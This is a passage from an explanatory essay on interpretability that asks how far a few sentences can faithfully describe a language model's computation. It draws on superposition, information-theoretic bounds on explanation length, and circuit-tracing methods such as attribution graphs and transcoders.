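# What a few sentences can convey about a large neural network's computation

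## What a short description of a network's computation has to cover

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, that takes in text and produces more text one piece at a time. Explanations of how a model reached a particular answer are usually between a sentence and a paragraph long. But a model performs billions of computations for every word, according to *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. A few sentences have to leave out most of that computation, and it is hard to know what they left out and whether what remains is true.

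In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from 2024, to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked it to explain briefly how it got there, it replied in one sentence that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. Children learn this method at school, and it does give 95. But when the researchers traced the computation inside the network, they found that it made a rough estimate of the total and, in parallel, calculated the last digit separately. The explanation is clear and arithmetically correct, but it misdescribes what the network did, and a reader couldn't discover the error from the sentence alone.

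### Inside the network

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters. The network turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Attention layers move information from one token position to another. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process the information at a single position, using large collections of simple units called neurons. Every layer adds its output to a running total at each position, called the residual stream, and later layers work from that total. The network converts the final list into a probability for each possible next token. A program picks one of these tokens and appends it to the text, and the process repeats.

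An activation is the list of numbers a network holds at one layer and one token position while it processes an input. Some authors use the word for the value of a single neuron. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares activations to brain activity, since they carry the content of the computation but a person looking at them sees only numbers.

The numbers inside a language model are hard to read because few neurons seem to stand for just one thing. Many respond to unrelated mixtures of inputs, as *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out. Directions, which are patterns across many numbers, more often have a recognisable meaning. A feature is a direction, or a learned unit that stands in for one, that responds to a recognisable property of the input or output. In one prompt that Lindsey and colleagues studied, features for the pregnancy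 disorder preeclampsia became active although the prompt listed only symptoms and never named the disorder.

Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues consider calling any function of the input a feature, but then "cat plus car" would count just as much as "cat". They also consider restricting the term to properties that people understand, but object that a network might well detect something real that no one has a concept for yet. Their working definition is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, which they admit is slightly circular. The definition matters for describing a network in words, because words exist for every feature if features are human concepts by definition, but otherwise some of the computation may have no ready vocabulary.

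Why do networks not simply give each feature its own neuron? The usual answer is superposition: a network represents more features than it has neurons, and so spreads each one over many. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate it with colours. Suppose there are two numbers in which to store any mixture of red, green and blue. With one number per colour, only two colours fit. Instead, draw the three colours as arrows of equal length, 120 degrees apart, and store a mixture as the sum of its arrows, each scaled by the amount of that colour:

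red = (1, 0), green = (−1/2, √3/2), blue = (−1/2, −√3/2).

All three colours now have a place, but anyone who sees only the stored numbers can't tell some mixtures apart. A dark red containing one third of full red lands on (1/3, 0). So does a salmon pink with full red and two thirds each of green and blue, because the green and blue arrows together cancel two thirds of the red. The ambiguity disappears if a mixture never contains more than two of the colours, which rules out the salmon.

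Superposition depends on sparsity, meaning that few features are active at any one time. Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored only the two most important. At 80 per cent sparsity it stored four, as two pairs of opposite arrows, and at 90 per cent it stored all five, as arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Sharing dimensions in this way causes interference, because one active feature looks like faint activity in its neighbours. Interference is less of a problem in high-dimensional spaces, since the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

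Ivanitskiy and colleagues list four quantities, each much larger than the one before: active features, neurons, total features, and possible combinations of active features. With only a thousand features, of which at most ten are active together, there are more than 10²³ combinations. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues used a dictionary of 30 million features. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper on methods, reports on the order of a hundred active features at each token position. A ten-token prompt therefore involves roughly a thousand active features, not counting the connections between them.

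Even an inventory of features is an approximation. The features belong to a substitute network that researchers train to imitate parts of the original, and they can measure what the substitute fails to reproduce but can't interpret it. Some meaningful structure also seems to be more complicated than a single direction.

### What the description is about, and who wrote it

A request to explain what a model is doing can be about several things. The narrowest is what information one activation, the list of numbers at a given layer and token, holds. A good answer may still leave open how the information got there and whether anything later in the network used it. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, the field that tries to work out networks' inner procedures, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) require that the information be used. They hold that a pattern of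 activations represents a property only if, among other things, removing that information would worsen the network's performance on the task.

A broader description covers the computation behind one answer, from the prompt to the output. Lindsey and colleagues study this computation with attribution graphs, diagrams for a single prompt that show which features influenced which others and how strongly. They treat their cases as proof that a mechanism exists in some contexts, but say they can't guarantee that it operates elsewhere.

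A still broader description covers a model's behaviour over all inputs, such as how it adds in general. This requires a researcher to study the connections between features that stay the same for every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues found that interference often makes these harder to interpret than the graph for one prompt. Observing behaviour alone doesn't avoid this problem. There are far too many possible inputs to cover individually, so, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue, an account based on behaviour either leaves out large regions of them or lumps different cases together. A writer can easily shift from one scope to another without noticing. For example, the claim "The model estimates the total and works out the last digit separately" may be well supported for 36+59 but a guess for twelve-digit sums.

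It also matters who writes the description. The easiest way to get one is to ask the model itself. But Lindsey and colleagues note that a model learns to explain by imitating explanations in its training data and learns to add through a different process, so its explanation of how it adds need not match how it actually does.

A researcher who has measured the inside of the network is in a better position to describe its computation, but still chooses what to include. Lindsey and colleagues call their own published diagrams "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications".

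More recently, the description may come from a second model trained to put activations into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to turn an activation into text and another to rebuild the activation from that text. The training rewards accurate rebuilding, which isn't quite the same as rewarding truth, and the text sometimes makes specific claims that are false (confabulations). Even then, the theme is usually right. For instance, the text for a passage about a historical dynasty might name a king whom the passage never mentions.

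### Faithfulness, omission and coverage

A description is faithful when its claims are true of the computation that produced the behaviour. An omission is a part of that computation that the description leaves out, whether or not its claims are true. A case much simpler than a language model shows how a description can be faithful and still have omissions.

Suppose a program decides loan applications by adding up points against the applicant, and refuses anyone with 50 or more. One application gets 100 points: 40 for existing debt, 25 for a missed payment, 15 for a short time in the current job, 12 for the size of the loan and 8 for the postcode. Here are three accounts of the refusal.

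- "Existing debt and a missed payment were among the things that counted against the application." This is faithful. It omits three causes and signals that there are others.
- "Existing debt and the applicant's age counted against the application." The program never used age, so this is partly false, and adding the missing causes wouldn't repair it.
- "The bank refused the application because of existing debt and a missed payment." Both causes are real. Yet most people would take the list to be complete, and would conclude that the postcode played no part.

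In *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, Sarkar (2022) distinguishes an incomplete model, which leaves out some feature of the world, from an incorrect one, which asserts that the feature is absent. The third account is hard to classify this way. Its wording asserts nothing about the postcode, but it leaves a reader with the same false belief that an outright denial would. Adding "only" before "because" would make the sentence false, while using "mainly" there instead would largely fix the problem.

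A description's coverage is the share of an effect, by a stated measure, that the factors it names account for. Debt and the missed payment contribute 65 of the 100 points, so their coverage measured by points is 65 per cent. Another measure is whether removing causes changes the outcome. Removing debt and the missed payment together leaves 35 points and the bank grants the loan, so by this test the two account for the whole decision. But removing any one of the five causes alone leaves at least 60 points and the bank still refuses, so tested singly, none of them made a difference. All of these results are correct. The choice of measure matters more in a real network, because features interact and the effect of removing two together may not equal the sum of their separate effects. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that one can only interpret a network at a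 given scale of precision, and add that one also has to choose the metric that defines precision.

High coverage doesn't guarantee that a description is good enough, either. The postcode supplied 8 points out of 100, but it may be the only one of the five that a regulator looking for discrimination needs to know about.

Researchers sometimes use "faithful" in a weaker sense, for any explanation that yields the same outputs as the model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this behavioural faithfulness and contrast it with explanatory faithfulness, which also requires the intermediate steps to match. Carrying the 1 gives the right total for every pair of numbers, so the model's account of itself is behaviourally faithful wherever the model adds correctly, but it isn't explanatorily faithful because the model's intermediate steps are different. The stricter sense matters when someone asks the model how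 it got its answer.

### Levels of description, and the complete one

The carrying story is tempting partly because the model did add the numbers. In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr separated three levels at which one can understand any machine that processes information, using a supermarket cash register as the example. The top level is what the machine computes and why. The register adds because addition fits our expectations about bills, such as that the order of the goods shouldn't change the total. The middle level is the procedure, including how the machine represents numbers. The register uses ordinary numerals and carries when a column exceeds 9, but other procedures would give the same totals. The bottom level is the hardware. A child with a pencil may follow the same procedure as the register on completely different hardware.

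In this scheme, "it added 36 and 59" is a faithful description at the top level but doesn't specify the procedure. "It carried the 1" is a false claim about the middle level. A short description can often stay true by moving up a level, but it may then no longer answer the reader's question. Marr makes a related point about notation. Writing a number in decimal, as 37, makes it easy to see whether it is a power of ten, while writing it in binary, as 100101, makes it easy to see whether it is a power of two. Each notation makes some information easier to see and other information harder to see, and so does each choice of words.

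Anyone with access to a neural network can record every multiplication and addition that led from the prompt to the output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this full trace the straightforward explanation. It exists for every network and every input, omits nothing, and amounts to a formal proof that this input gives this output. But it is useless to a reader, because a billion operations would take about 32 years to read at one per second, and the reader would then know how the numbers were calculated but not that the model was estimating a total. Compressing the trace wouldn't help. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi remark, a zip file doesn't obviously give anyone more understanding than the original. Sarkar notes that any explanation of a prediction loses information unless it lists all the model's parameters and activations.

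A description can lose information and still be useful. Marr's example is gas in a bottle, which physicists describe by temperature, pressure and density rather than with an equation for every particle. That short description is accurate, and it works because the behaviour of the gas as a whole hardly depends on the details left out. It is an open question whether a few quantities like temperature could describe a language model's computation well enough for most purposes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use "explanatory optimism" for the view that people can understand all or most of what is important in a network's behaviour. They think the field can't succeed unless some version of this view is true, but they offer it as a conjecture and don't argue for it.

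## How much a few sentences can carry, and what is proved about the shortfall

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Counting in bits lets us compare the size of an explanation with the size of what it explains.

Sixty words come to about 360 characters, including spaces. In 1951 Claude Shannon had people guess a text letter by letter, and estimated from their guesses that printed English carries roughly 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character. The figure is low because most letters are easy to guess from the ones before them. Sixty words therefore carry roughly 220 to 470 bits.

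Lindsey and colleagues used a dictionary of 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku. If a hundred of those features are active at one token position, there are about 2¹⁹⁵⁹ possible combinations, so naming the active ones takes about 1,960 bits if all combinations are equally likely. At nearly 20 bits per feature, sixty words would cover perhaps ten or twenty of the hundred. Recording how strongly each one is active, on a scale of eight levels, would add 3 bits per feature, or 300 in all. These totals are for a single token position and leave out the connections between features.

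Part of the shortfall comes from writing in English. A string of 360 characters chosen freely from a keyboard can hold about 2,360 bits, enough for the whole list and the strengths. But it would look random, and a reader would need a computer to decode it.

### Why the real figure is lower

The count of 1,960 bits assumes that every combination of features is equally likely, which is certainly wrong. Some features are much more common than others, and many are often active together. A passage that activates a feature for preeclampsia will probably activate features for pregnancy and blood pressure too. If two features are always active together, naming the second after the first takes no extra bits. If the second is active nine times out of ten when the first is, saying whether it is active in those cases takes just under half a bit on average.

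The prompt sets a much lower limit on the count. A network computes its activations from the prompt and its own parameters by fixed arithmetic, so anyone who has the network and the prompt can work out every active feature at every position. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, specifying a ten-token prompt takes at most 166 bits. Strictly speaking, then, a short sentence can identify the network's complete internal state by quoting the prompt.

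Nobody would accept that as an explanation, because people can't run a large network in their heads. A useful description gives them results they couldn't compute themselves, but ordinary information theory doesn't account for how much computation those results take. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* that standard measures of complexity assume unlimited computing capacity, which people don't have.

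They also stress that the complexity of an explanation depends on the goals, prior knowledge and abilities of whoever interprets it. The four words "it carried the 1" are enough for someone who learned column addition at school, but someone who didn't would need a paragraph. Similarly, a 25-bit number can pick out one feature from 30 million only for a reader who already has the dictionary. Prior knowledge shortens the message because the reader already knows most of what it would otherwise have to explain. But the reader may also assume details that are true of the familiar idea and not of the network.

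### Trading bits for accuracy

A description doesn't have to identify the activation exactly. Rate-distortion theory, which Shannon also began, tells how many bits are necessary for a given level of accuracy. Let X be the original, such as an activation, and let X̂ be the version that someone rebuilds from the message. The rate-distortion function is

R(D) = the smallest value of I(X; X̂) among all ways of producing X̂ from X with an average error of at most D.

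Here I(X; X̂) is the mutual information, the number of bits that X̂ provides about X. No code can keep the average error within D while using fewer than R(D) bits on average. Codes that handle many activations together can get arbitrarily close to R(D).

The function has a simple form for a number that follows a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with variance σ², when the error is the squared difference. It is ½ log₂(σ²/D), as long as D is no larger than σ². Fraction of variance explained, or FVE, is a common way to score a reconstruction: 0 is no better than guessing the average and 1 is perfect. Since FVE equals 1 − D/σ², the formula becomes

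R = ½ log₂(1/(1 − FVE)) bits per dimension.

An FVE of 0.5 requires half a bit per dimension, 0.75 requires one bit, 0.9 about 1.7 bits and 0.99 about 3.3. Each additional bit per dimension divides the remaining error by four.

How much a paragraph can convey about an activation depends heavily on how much the activation's variance is concentrated in a few directions. Suppose an activation consists of 4,000 independent Gaussian numbers with equal variance. An FVE of 0.75 then takes 4,000 bits, and the 220 to 470 bits in sixty words could reach only 0.07 to 0.15. If instead 200 directions contain 90 per cent of the variance, the same sixty words could reach about 0.70 to 0.86 by using every bit to describe those directions.

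The Gaussian formula is also a worst case. Any other distribution with the same variances needs no more bits, so the formula can't prove that sixty words are too few for a real activation. Showing that requires measurement, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did with their natural language autoencoders. But readable English is unlikely to be close to the best possible code for activations.

Squared error also gives the most weight to the directions that vary the most, which may not be the ones that matter. A direction with very little variance could determine whether the model answers 95 or 94, so a text that recovers 90 per cent of the variance may still miss what the reader wanted to know.

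### Sparse autoencoders as short messages

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation as a long list of numbers, nearly all zero, then rebuilds the activation from the list. Each position in the list corresponds to a learned feature. Researchers train the network to keep the squared error small while using few features at a time. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) describes this as communication. A sender and a receiver agree on a dictionary of features in advance, the sender transmits only the active features and their strengths, and the receiver rebuilds the activation. The rate is the average number of active features, and the distortion is the average squared error.

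Counting features is different from counting bits. A common feature adds as much to the count as a rare one, and two features that always occur together add two, although the second carries no new information. Training an autoencoder to minimize this count therefore favors merging the pair into one feature.

Mencattini and colleagues therefore add a third quantity, polysemanticity, the degree to which learned features mix several concepts. They prove that a stricter limit on mixing can never improve the best achievable rate or distortion, because it only removes candidates. To find out how much a stricter limit worsens them, they use a toy model in which each concept is either present or absent and has its own direction at right angles to all the others. In this model, the squared error equals the number of concepts the reconstruction leaves out plus the number it wrongly includes.

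In a small example with ten passages, eight are recipes written as commands, one is a recipe without commands, and one contains commands but no recipe. The autoencoder has room for only one feature. If that feature stands for "recipe", it makes nine errors, all omissions, because it leaves out the commands in nine passages. If it stands for "recipe with commands" and is active on all ten passages, it makes only two errors, both false additions, because two of the passages lack one of the concepts. Training would favour this merged feature because the error measure treats omissions and false additions as equally bad. Someone who wants a short description to be true might well prefer the nine omissions.

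The toy model rests on strong assumptions, and Mencattini and colleagues present its results as principles rather than exact predictions for real autoencoders. They also tested nine existing interpretability scores on autoencoders for Gemma, a family of open models from Google. If these scores tracked polysemanticity, they argue, autoencoders with fewer active features and lower error should generally score as more polysemantic. None of the scores clearly showed this pattern. In one set of autoencoders, a score that uses a language model as judge showed the opposite pattern in 89 per cent of comparisons. This result is hard to interpret because the theorem is about the best autoencoder within each limit, while the test compares individual autoencoders. A badly trained autoencoder can have more active features, higher error and more polysemanticity than another.

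### Kolmogorov complexity and the gap theorem

Rate-distortion theory deals with averages over many possible messages. Kolmogorov complexity instead measures how long a description of one particular object has to be, defined as the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces it. A string that repeats "01" a million times has very low complexity because one line of code prints it, while a record of two million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself. The complexity of a function is the length of the shortest program that computes it for every input. Changing the programming language alters these lengths by at most a constant, but no general procedure can calculate them.

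A large network can have low complexity. The size of its parameter file sets an upper limit on this complexity, but if a network with billions of parameters only added numbers correctly, a few lines of code could compute the same function.

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, builds a theory of explanation on this measure. The model is a function f from inputs to outputs. An explanation is another function g, with the same kinds of input and output, that approximates f and is simple enough for people to understand. Rao uses complexity as the test of simplicity: g qualifies if its complexity K(g) is at most some limit k. The explanation error function is then

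ε_f(k) = the smallest error between f and g among all functions g with K(g) ≤ k.

The error can be the average over the inputs that occur or the worst case over all inputs. It never increases as k rises, and it reaches zero by the time k equals K(f), because the model itself then counts as an explanation.

Rao's central result is the complexity gap theorem. If K(g) is less than K(f) by more than a constant, f and g must disagree on at least one input. The proof is by contradiction. If f and g agreed on every input, they would be the same function, so the shortest program for g would also compute f. But that program is shorter than the shortest program that computes f, which is impossible.

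This is correct, but it follows almost directly from the definition, and a single disagreement may not matter. For example, a network might add any two numbers correctly except for some random errors on numbers with more than fifty digits. A program that reproduces all the errors may have to be very long. The description "It adds the numbers" is far simpler. It disagrees with the network somewhere, as the theorem requires, but it matches the network's output on every sum anyone is likely to type.

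Rao also states that every explanation simpler than the model has an error greater than zero, both in the worst case and on average. The claim about the average is false when some inputs never occur. If a model f outputs 0 on every input that occurs and follows a complicated rule on all the others, the function that always outputs 0 is much simpler than f and has an average error of exactly zero. Rao considers inputs that never occur and argues that a simpler function plus corrections for those inputs would give an impossibly short program for f, but the corrections may take as many bits as f itself. This exception could easily matter in practice, since most possible strings of characters are gibberish that nobody will ever give to a language model.

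Rao's proof is also weak on the size of the error. Its lower bound for the worst case is the smallest possible difference between two distinct outputs. That is one wrong category for a model that sorts images into categories, but zero for a model whose outputs can vary continuously, because two such outputs can be arbitrarily close. Rao argues that no regulator can have unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible error all at once. But the bound doesn't grow with the model's complexity, so the proof shows at most that there will be some error, which could be negligible.

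### Random functions, many inputs and local explanations

Short explanations of a random function can be proved to have a large error, almost certainly. Such a function takes n yes-or-no inputs and gives the result of a separate coin toss for each of the 2ⁿ combinations. Any one explanation has only a tiny chance of matching at least three quarters of the tosses, and there are fewer than 2ᵏ⁺¹ explanations with complexity up to k. If k is small enough, almost certainly none of them matches that well. Rao claims that this holds for explanations nearly as long as the complete table of tosses, but the proof works only up to about 18 per cent of the table's length.

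The claim can't be true much beyond that. For fair coin tosses, with D as the share that the explanation gets wrong, the rate-distortion function is

R(D) = 1 + D log₂ D + (1 − D) log₂(1 − D) bits per toss.

At D = ¼ this is 0.19, so for a large table, an explanation one fifth as long as the table can get three quarters of the entries right. A trained network isn't a table of coin tosses, or it couldn't generalise to new inputs.

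Another of Rao's results concerns models with many numerical inputs. Suppose a model has d inputs, each between 0 and 1, and L limits how steeply its output can change. One way to describe the model is to divide the input space into small cubes and give one output for each. To keep the error below δ, the number of cubes must grow roughly as (L/δ)ᵈ. With L = 1 and an error of 0.1, Rao's construction needs 64 cubes for two inputs and about a trillion for ten.

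This proves that a table of that size is enough, but a much shorter description may exist. For example, the average of the inputs also changes gradually, and one line describes it however many inputs there are. Rao also gives a lower bound and says it confirms that exponential growth is unavoidable. But solving that bound for the length of the explanation gives only about d × log₂(L/δ) bits, or 33 bits for the case with ten inputs.

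For the hardest functions, the length of the explanation does grow exponentially, but proving this takes a different argument. It uses functions with a small bump in every cube, pointing either up or down. If the bumps are taller than δ, no single explanation can be within δ of two different patterns of bumps. N cubes allow 2ᴺ patterns, and each needs its own explanation, so most of the explanations must be around N bits long.

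The inputs that occur in practice may be less varied than d suggests. Rao shows that if they lie on a structure with fewer dimensions, the smaller number replaces d in the exponent. For example, inputs with a thousand dimensions might all lie on a ten-dimensional surface. The description would then be far shorter, but a table with a trillion entries would still be much too long for a paragraph.

Explanations can also be local, which means they only have to be accurate near one input. A global explanation has to be accurate near every input, so the best local explanation of a given length is at least as good as the best global one. Rao argues that local explanations can be much shorter, with a length that grows only as the logarithm of Lr/δ, where r is the radius of the neighbourhood. The proof works when r is at most δ/L, because the output then changes so little that a single number describes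 it. For larger neighbourhoods, the proof uses a program that looks up the output for each part of the neighbourhood, but it doesn't count the bits needed to store those outputs. If they are counted, the explanation's length can again grow exponentially with d.

The part that holds isn't very informative. "For inputs very close to this one, the output is about 95" is short and accurate but explains nothing. Local explanations may still be much shorter in practice, as a diagram for one prompt is simpler than an account of how a model adds in general, but Rao's theorem doesn't establish this.

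### A bound that takes performance into account

Unlike Rao's functions, which give a single output for each input, a language model gives a probability for each possible output. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) proves a result for models that output probabilities. The result also depends on how well the model performs.

Let Q(y|x) be the probability that the model gives to output y when the input is x. The log-perplexity, −log₂ Q(y|x), measures how surprising y is to the model in bits. It is 0 if the model was certain of y and 10 if it gave y one chance in 1,024. Let C(y|x) be the length of the shortest program that produces y when it has x to work from. Finally, Suzuki and Wang call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate all the model's probabilities for the input x, to any precision. Their theorem is that

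log-perplexity of y + bits in the explanation ≥ C(y|x), up to small terms.

The small terms are a constant and twice the logarithm of the explanation's length.

The proof combines a completely faithful explanation with a code for y. Anyone who has the explanation can calculate the probabilities of the outputs and give short codes to likely ones and long codes to unlikely ones. The code for y takes about as many bits as the log-perplexity of y. The explanation and the code together are enough to rebuild y, so their combined length can't be much less than the length of the shortest program for y. The logarithmic term covers the bits that mark where the explanation ends and the code begins.

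If the right outputs are complex and the model predicts them well, C(y|x) is large and the log-perplexity is small, so the explanation must be long. Suzuki and Wang call this a quadrilemma, because a complex environment, good performance, an interpretable explanation and complete faithfulness can't all go together. They need only assume that an interpretable explanation has to be short. The theorem also rules out a long explanation that is easy to follow because it is repetitive, since a repetitive text has a short equivalent.

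The theorem is easiest to see with a memorised text. When a user asks for a particular poem and the model is almost certain to recite it correctly, the log-perplexity is close to zero. Presumably, no short program can produce the poem from its title. A completely faithful explanation must therefore contain the poem in some form, which takes about as many bits as the poem itself. However, a person who asks why the model recited the poem usually has the poem already.

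For a one-token answer, the theorem puts almost no lower limit on the explanation's length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a program can specify any token in 17 bits plus a constant, so the bound never requires an explanation longer than about three characters. For 36+59, the limit is even lower because a short program can calculate the answer from the prompt.

Long outputs leave more room for the theorem to matter, but length alone isn't enough. When a model picks at random among many acceptable ways to continue a text, the output is complex but its log-perplexity is also high, so the two quantities may nearly cancel and leave little for the explanation to supply. Suzuki and Wang raise this objection and reply that the cancellation doesn't happen in general. The poem is one case where the two don't cancel. We can't calculate how much remains for an ordinary answer, because C(y|x) isn't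 computable. Suzuki and Wang hypothesize that it is large, since nobody managed to write a short program that produced good text in the decades before large language models.

Suzuki and Wang point out that the output can include the network's internal values without changing the mathematics, which makes the bound much stronger. The network computes these values deterministically from the prompt, so their log-perplexity is zero. The explanation must therefore be about as long as the shortest program that produces them from the prompt. At 16 bits a number, the 4,000 numbers for one token at one layer take 64,000 bits to write out. The shortest program might be smaller, but it would be very surprising if it fitted into 470 bits.

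A model's code and parameters are always available as a completely faithful explanation. Suzuki and Wang calculate that a model with seven billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 56 billion bits. A person reading non-fiction day and night at 238 words a minute would read about 4 billion bits of stored text a year, so reading the parameters at that rate would take fourteen years.

A "completely faithful" explanation here is one that is true and leaves nothing out. The theorem shows that, under certain conditions, a short description must omit something, but not that it must say anything false. Suzuki and Wang therefore advise explaining only the parts of the behaviour that matter for the application, and every sentence of such an explanation can be true.

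### Matching outputs and true sentences

Both theorems are about agreement between outputs. Rao's explanations are functions that make predictions, and Suzuki and Wang's have to determine the model's probabilities exactly. The sentence "A rough estimate of the total contributed to the answer 95" can be true without doing either. It predicts no outputs, so Rao's error function doesn't apply to it, and it falls far short of complete faithfulness.

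An explanation can also have zero error without describing how the model computed its answer. By Rao's definition, carrying the 1 has zero error on every sum the model gets right, but Claude 3.5 Haiku didn't add 36 and 59 that way.

Mathematicians have long known of different methods that always give the same answer. Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, compares two versions of Euclid's procedure for finding the largest number that divides two others exactly. One version repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger, and the other takes the remainder after division. For 48 and 18, both give 6. A program that follows the first version also follows the second, because repeated subtraction is one way to get a remainder, but a program that gets the remainder another way follows only the second. "It takes the remainder" is therefore true of more programs than "it subtracts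 repeatedly". Checking outputs cannot show whether a program subtracts repeatedly, because both versions give the same outputs.

### Description length as a goal for interpretability methods

Some researchers explicitly aim for short descriptions but require them to match the network's inner parts as well as its outputs. Gauderis and colleagues start from the principle of minimum description length, which selects the theory that minimises its own length plus the length of the corrections needed to recover the data exactly. When data are noisy, researchers don't know how much of them a theory ought to reproduce, but a network's computation is fully available. Gauderis and colleagues can therefore fix the accuracy they want in advance and look for the shortest explanation that achieves it, which is a rate-distortion problem.

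Their accuracy requirement applies to each component separately. The explanation of a component must make it possible to reconstruct what that component does to within a set tolerance. Without this rule, one could describe every part of a network as "a mathematical function", which is true but useless.

They divide the length of an explanation into two portions. The first describes the network's parts and how they connect. Dividing a network into smaller parts makes each part simpler but adds connections, so some level of detail is best. The second portion relates the parts to concepts the reader already has. Only the length of the first can be calculated from the network alone. A more compact set of parts may be harder to put into words, in which case the explanation improves only if the first portion shrinks by at least as much as the second grows.

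Gauderis and colleagues expect compact parts to be understandable because they adopt the explanatory optimism of Ayonrinde and Jaburi, the view that people often have concepts for the regularities a network uses to solve a task. They don't claim to prove this view, but they show that if a code gives shorter descriptions to the kinds of structure that people find easier to interpret, compressing the network with that code will also improve the explanation. Whether anyone has such a code is an empirical question.

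In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) use training to find short descriptions. They split the network's tables of parameters into many simple pieces that add up to the original, and train the pieces so that only a few are necessary for any given input. The list of pieces necessary for an input is then a short description of what the network used to process it.

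To check that the list is complete, Bushnaq and colleagues remove the supposedly unnecessary pieces, wholly or in part, and see whether the output changes. Removing them all at once can miss some effects, because two pieces that push the output in opposite directions may cancel out. They therefore also search for the combinations of removals that change the output most, and train the pieces so that the output withstands those too. This makes omissions from a short list easier to detect.

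They applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and found that most of the pieces were individually interpretable. The list is short only in that it contains few pieces. Someone still has to describe in words what each piece does, and the method doesn't count the length of those descriptions.

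## Cutting millions of connections down to a few named factors

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the case of a 32-year-old woman who was 30 weeks pregnant. She had severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure was 162/98, and her liver enzymes were mildly raised. The model had to pick one other symptom to ask her about, and it chose visual disturbances.

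In one sentence, the published explanation is that the patient's condition activated features for preeclampsia, and those features promoted symptoms that would help to confirm it. To reach this explanation, the researchers simplified the computation several times. The losses from the early simplifications have been measured, but the losses from the last ones have not.

### The replacement model and its errors

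Circuit tracing, Ameisen and colleagues' method, starts by replacing the network's MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder. This is a large set of features, each of which reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. As with a sparse autoencoder, training favours low reconstruction error and few active features. The largest transcoder for Haiku averaged 235 active features per token and had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent.

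Ameisen and colleagues tested how much this error matters by running the replacement for a smaller, 18-layer research model on its own. Its most likely next token matched the original's in about half of the cases. They used only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence, so the test left out the easy cases. We can't tell from this figure how often the replacement for Haiku would match.

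A replacement that disagrees with the model half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer. For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore calculate the transcoder's error at every layer and token position and add it back as an error term. They also keep the attention patterns, which determine how much information each position takes from each earlier one, the same as in the original model. The corrected replacement gives exactly the same output as the original, but only because the error terms supply what the transcoder missed.

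Error terms influence later features, but researchers can't trace what produced them. In one case, a user asked for malware in scrambled capital letters and Haiku refused. Nearly everything on the tokens of the request was an error term, so the researchers could see features for refusal but not what had activated them. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a joint review by researchers from five organisations, reports that error terms make important circuits impossible to trace in many cases.

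The replacement may also reach the same result in a different way from the original network. Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the research model should continue with Denmark. When Ameisen and colleagues used a separate transcoder for each layer, they found a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, and Copenhagen and Denmark features that strengthened each other. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed the repeated Copenhagen features into the first layer. The resulting graph is much easier to read but doesn't show the mutual strengthening. If the original network does work that way, a description based on the simpler graph could be wrong about the mechanism as well as incomplete.

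### From millions of edges to a readable graph

An attribution graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. The strength of an edge is the activation of its source node times a weight. Because the researchers have fixed everything else, the input to a feature is exactly the sum of the strengths of the edges leading into it. Even a short prompt can have millions of edges.

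To decide which nodes to keep, Ameisen and colleagues calculate each node's influence on the output along all possible paths. They ignore the signs of the edges and scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If A is the table of these scaled edges, then A² gives the strength of all two-step paths, A³ that of all three-step paths, and so on. The total is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I,

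where I is the identity matrix.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The output gets 80 per cent of its input from a "say Austin" feature and 20 per cent directly from a "Texas" feature. "Say Austin" gets 75 per cent of its input from "Texas" and 25 per cent from "capital". The total influence of "Texas" is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.8, and that of "capital" is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. This calculation ignores signs, so a feature that pushes against "Austin" would score as highly as one that pushes equally hard for it.

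Pruning keeps the most influential nodes until they hold 80 per cent of the total influence, and then keeps the strongest of the remaining edges. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges, while the behaviour explained falls by only 20 per cent. The measure here is completeness, the share of the inputs to important nodes that comes from tokens and features still in the graph, and not from error terms or deleted nodes. It is a form of coverage. For a prompt that ends by abbreviating "The International Advanced Security Group", Ameisen and colleagues compared four cut-offs:

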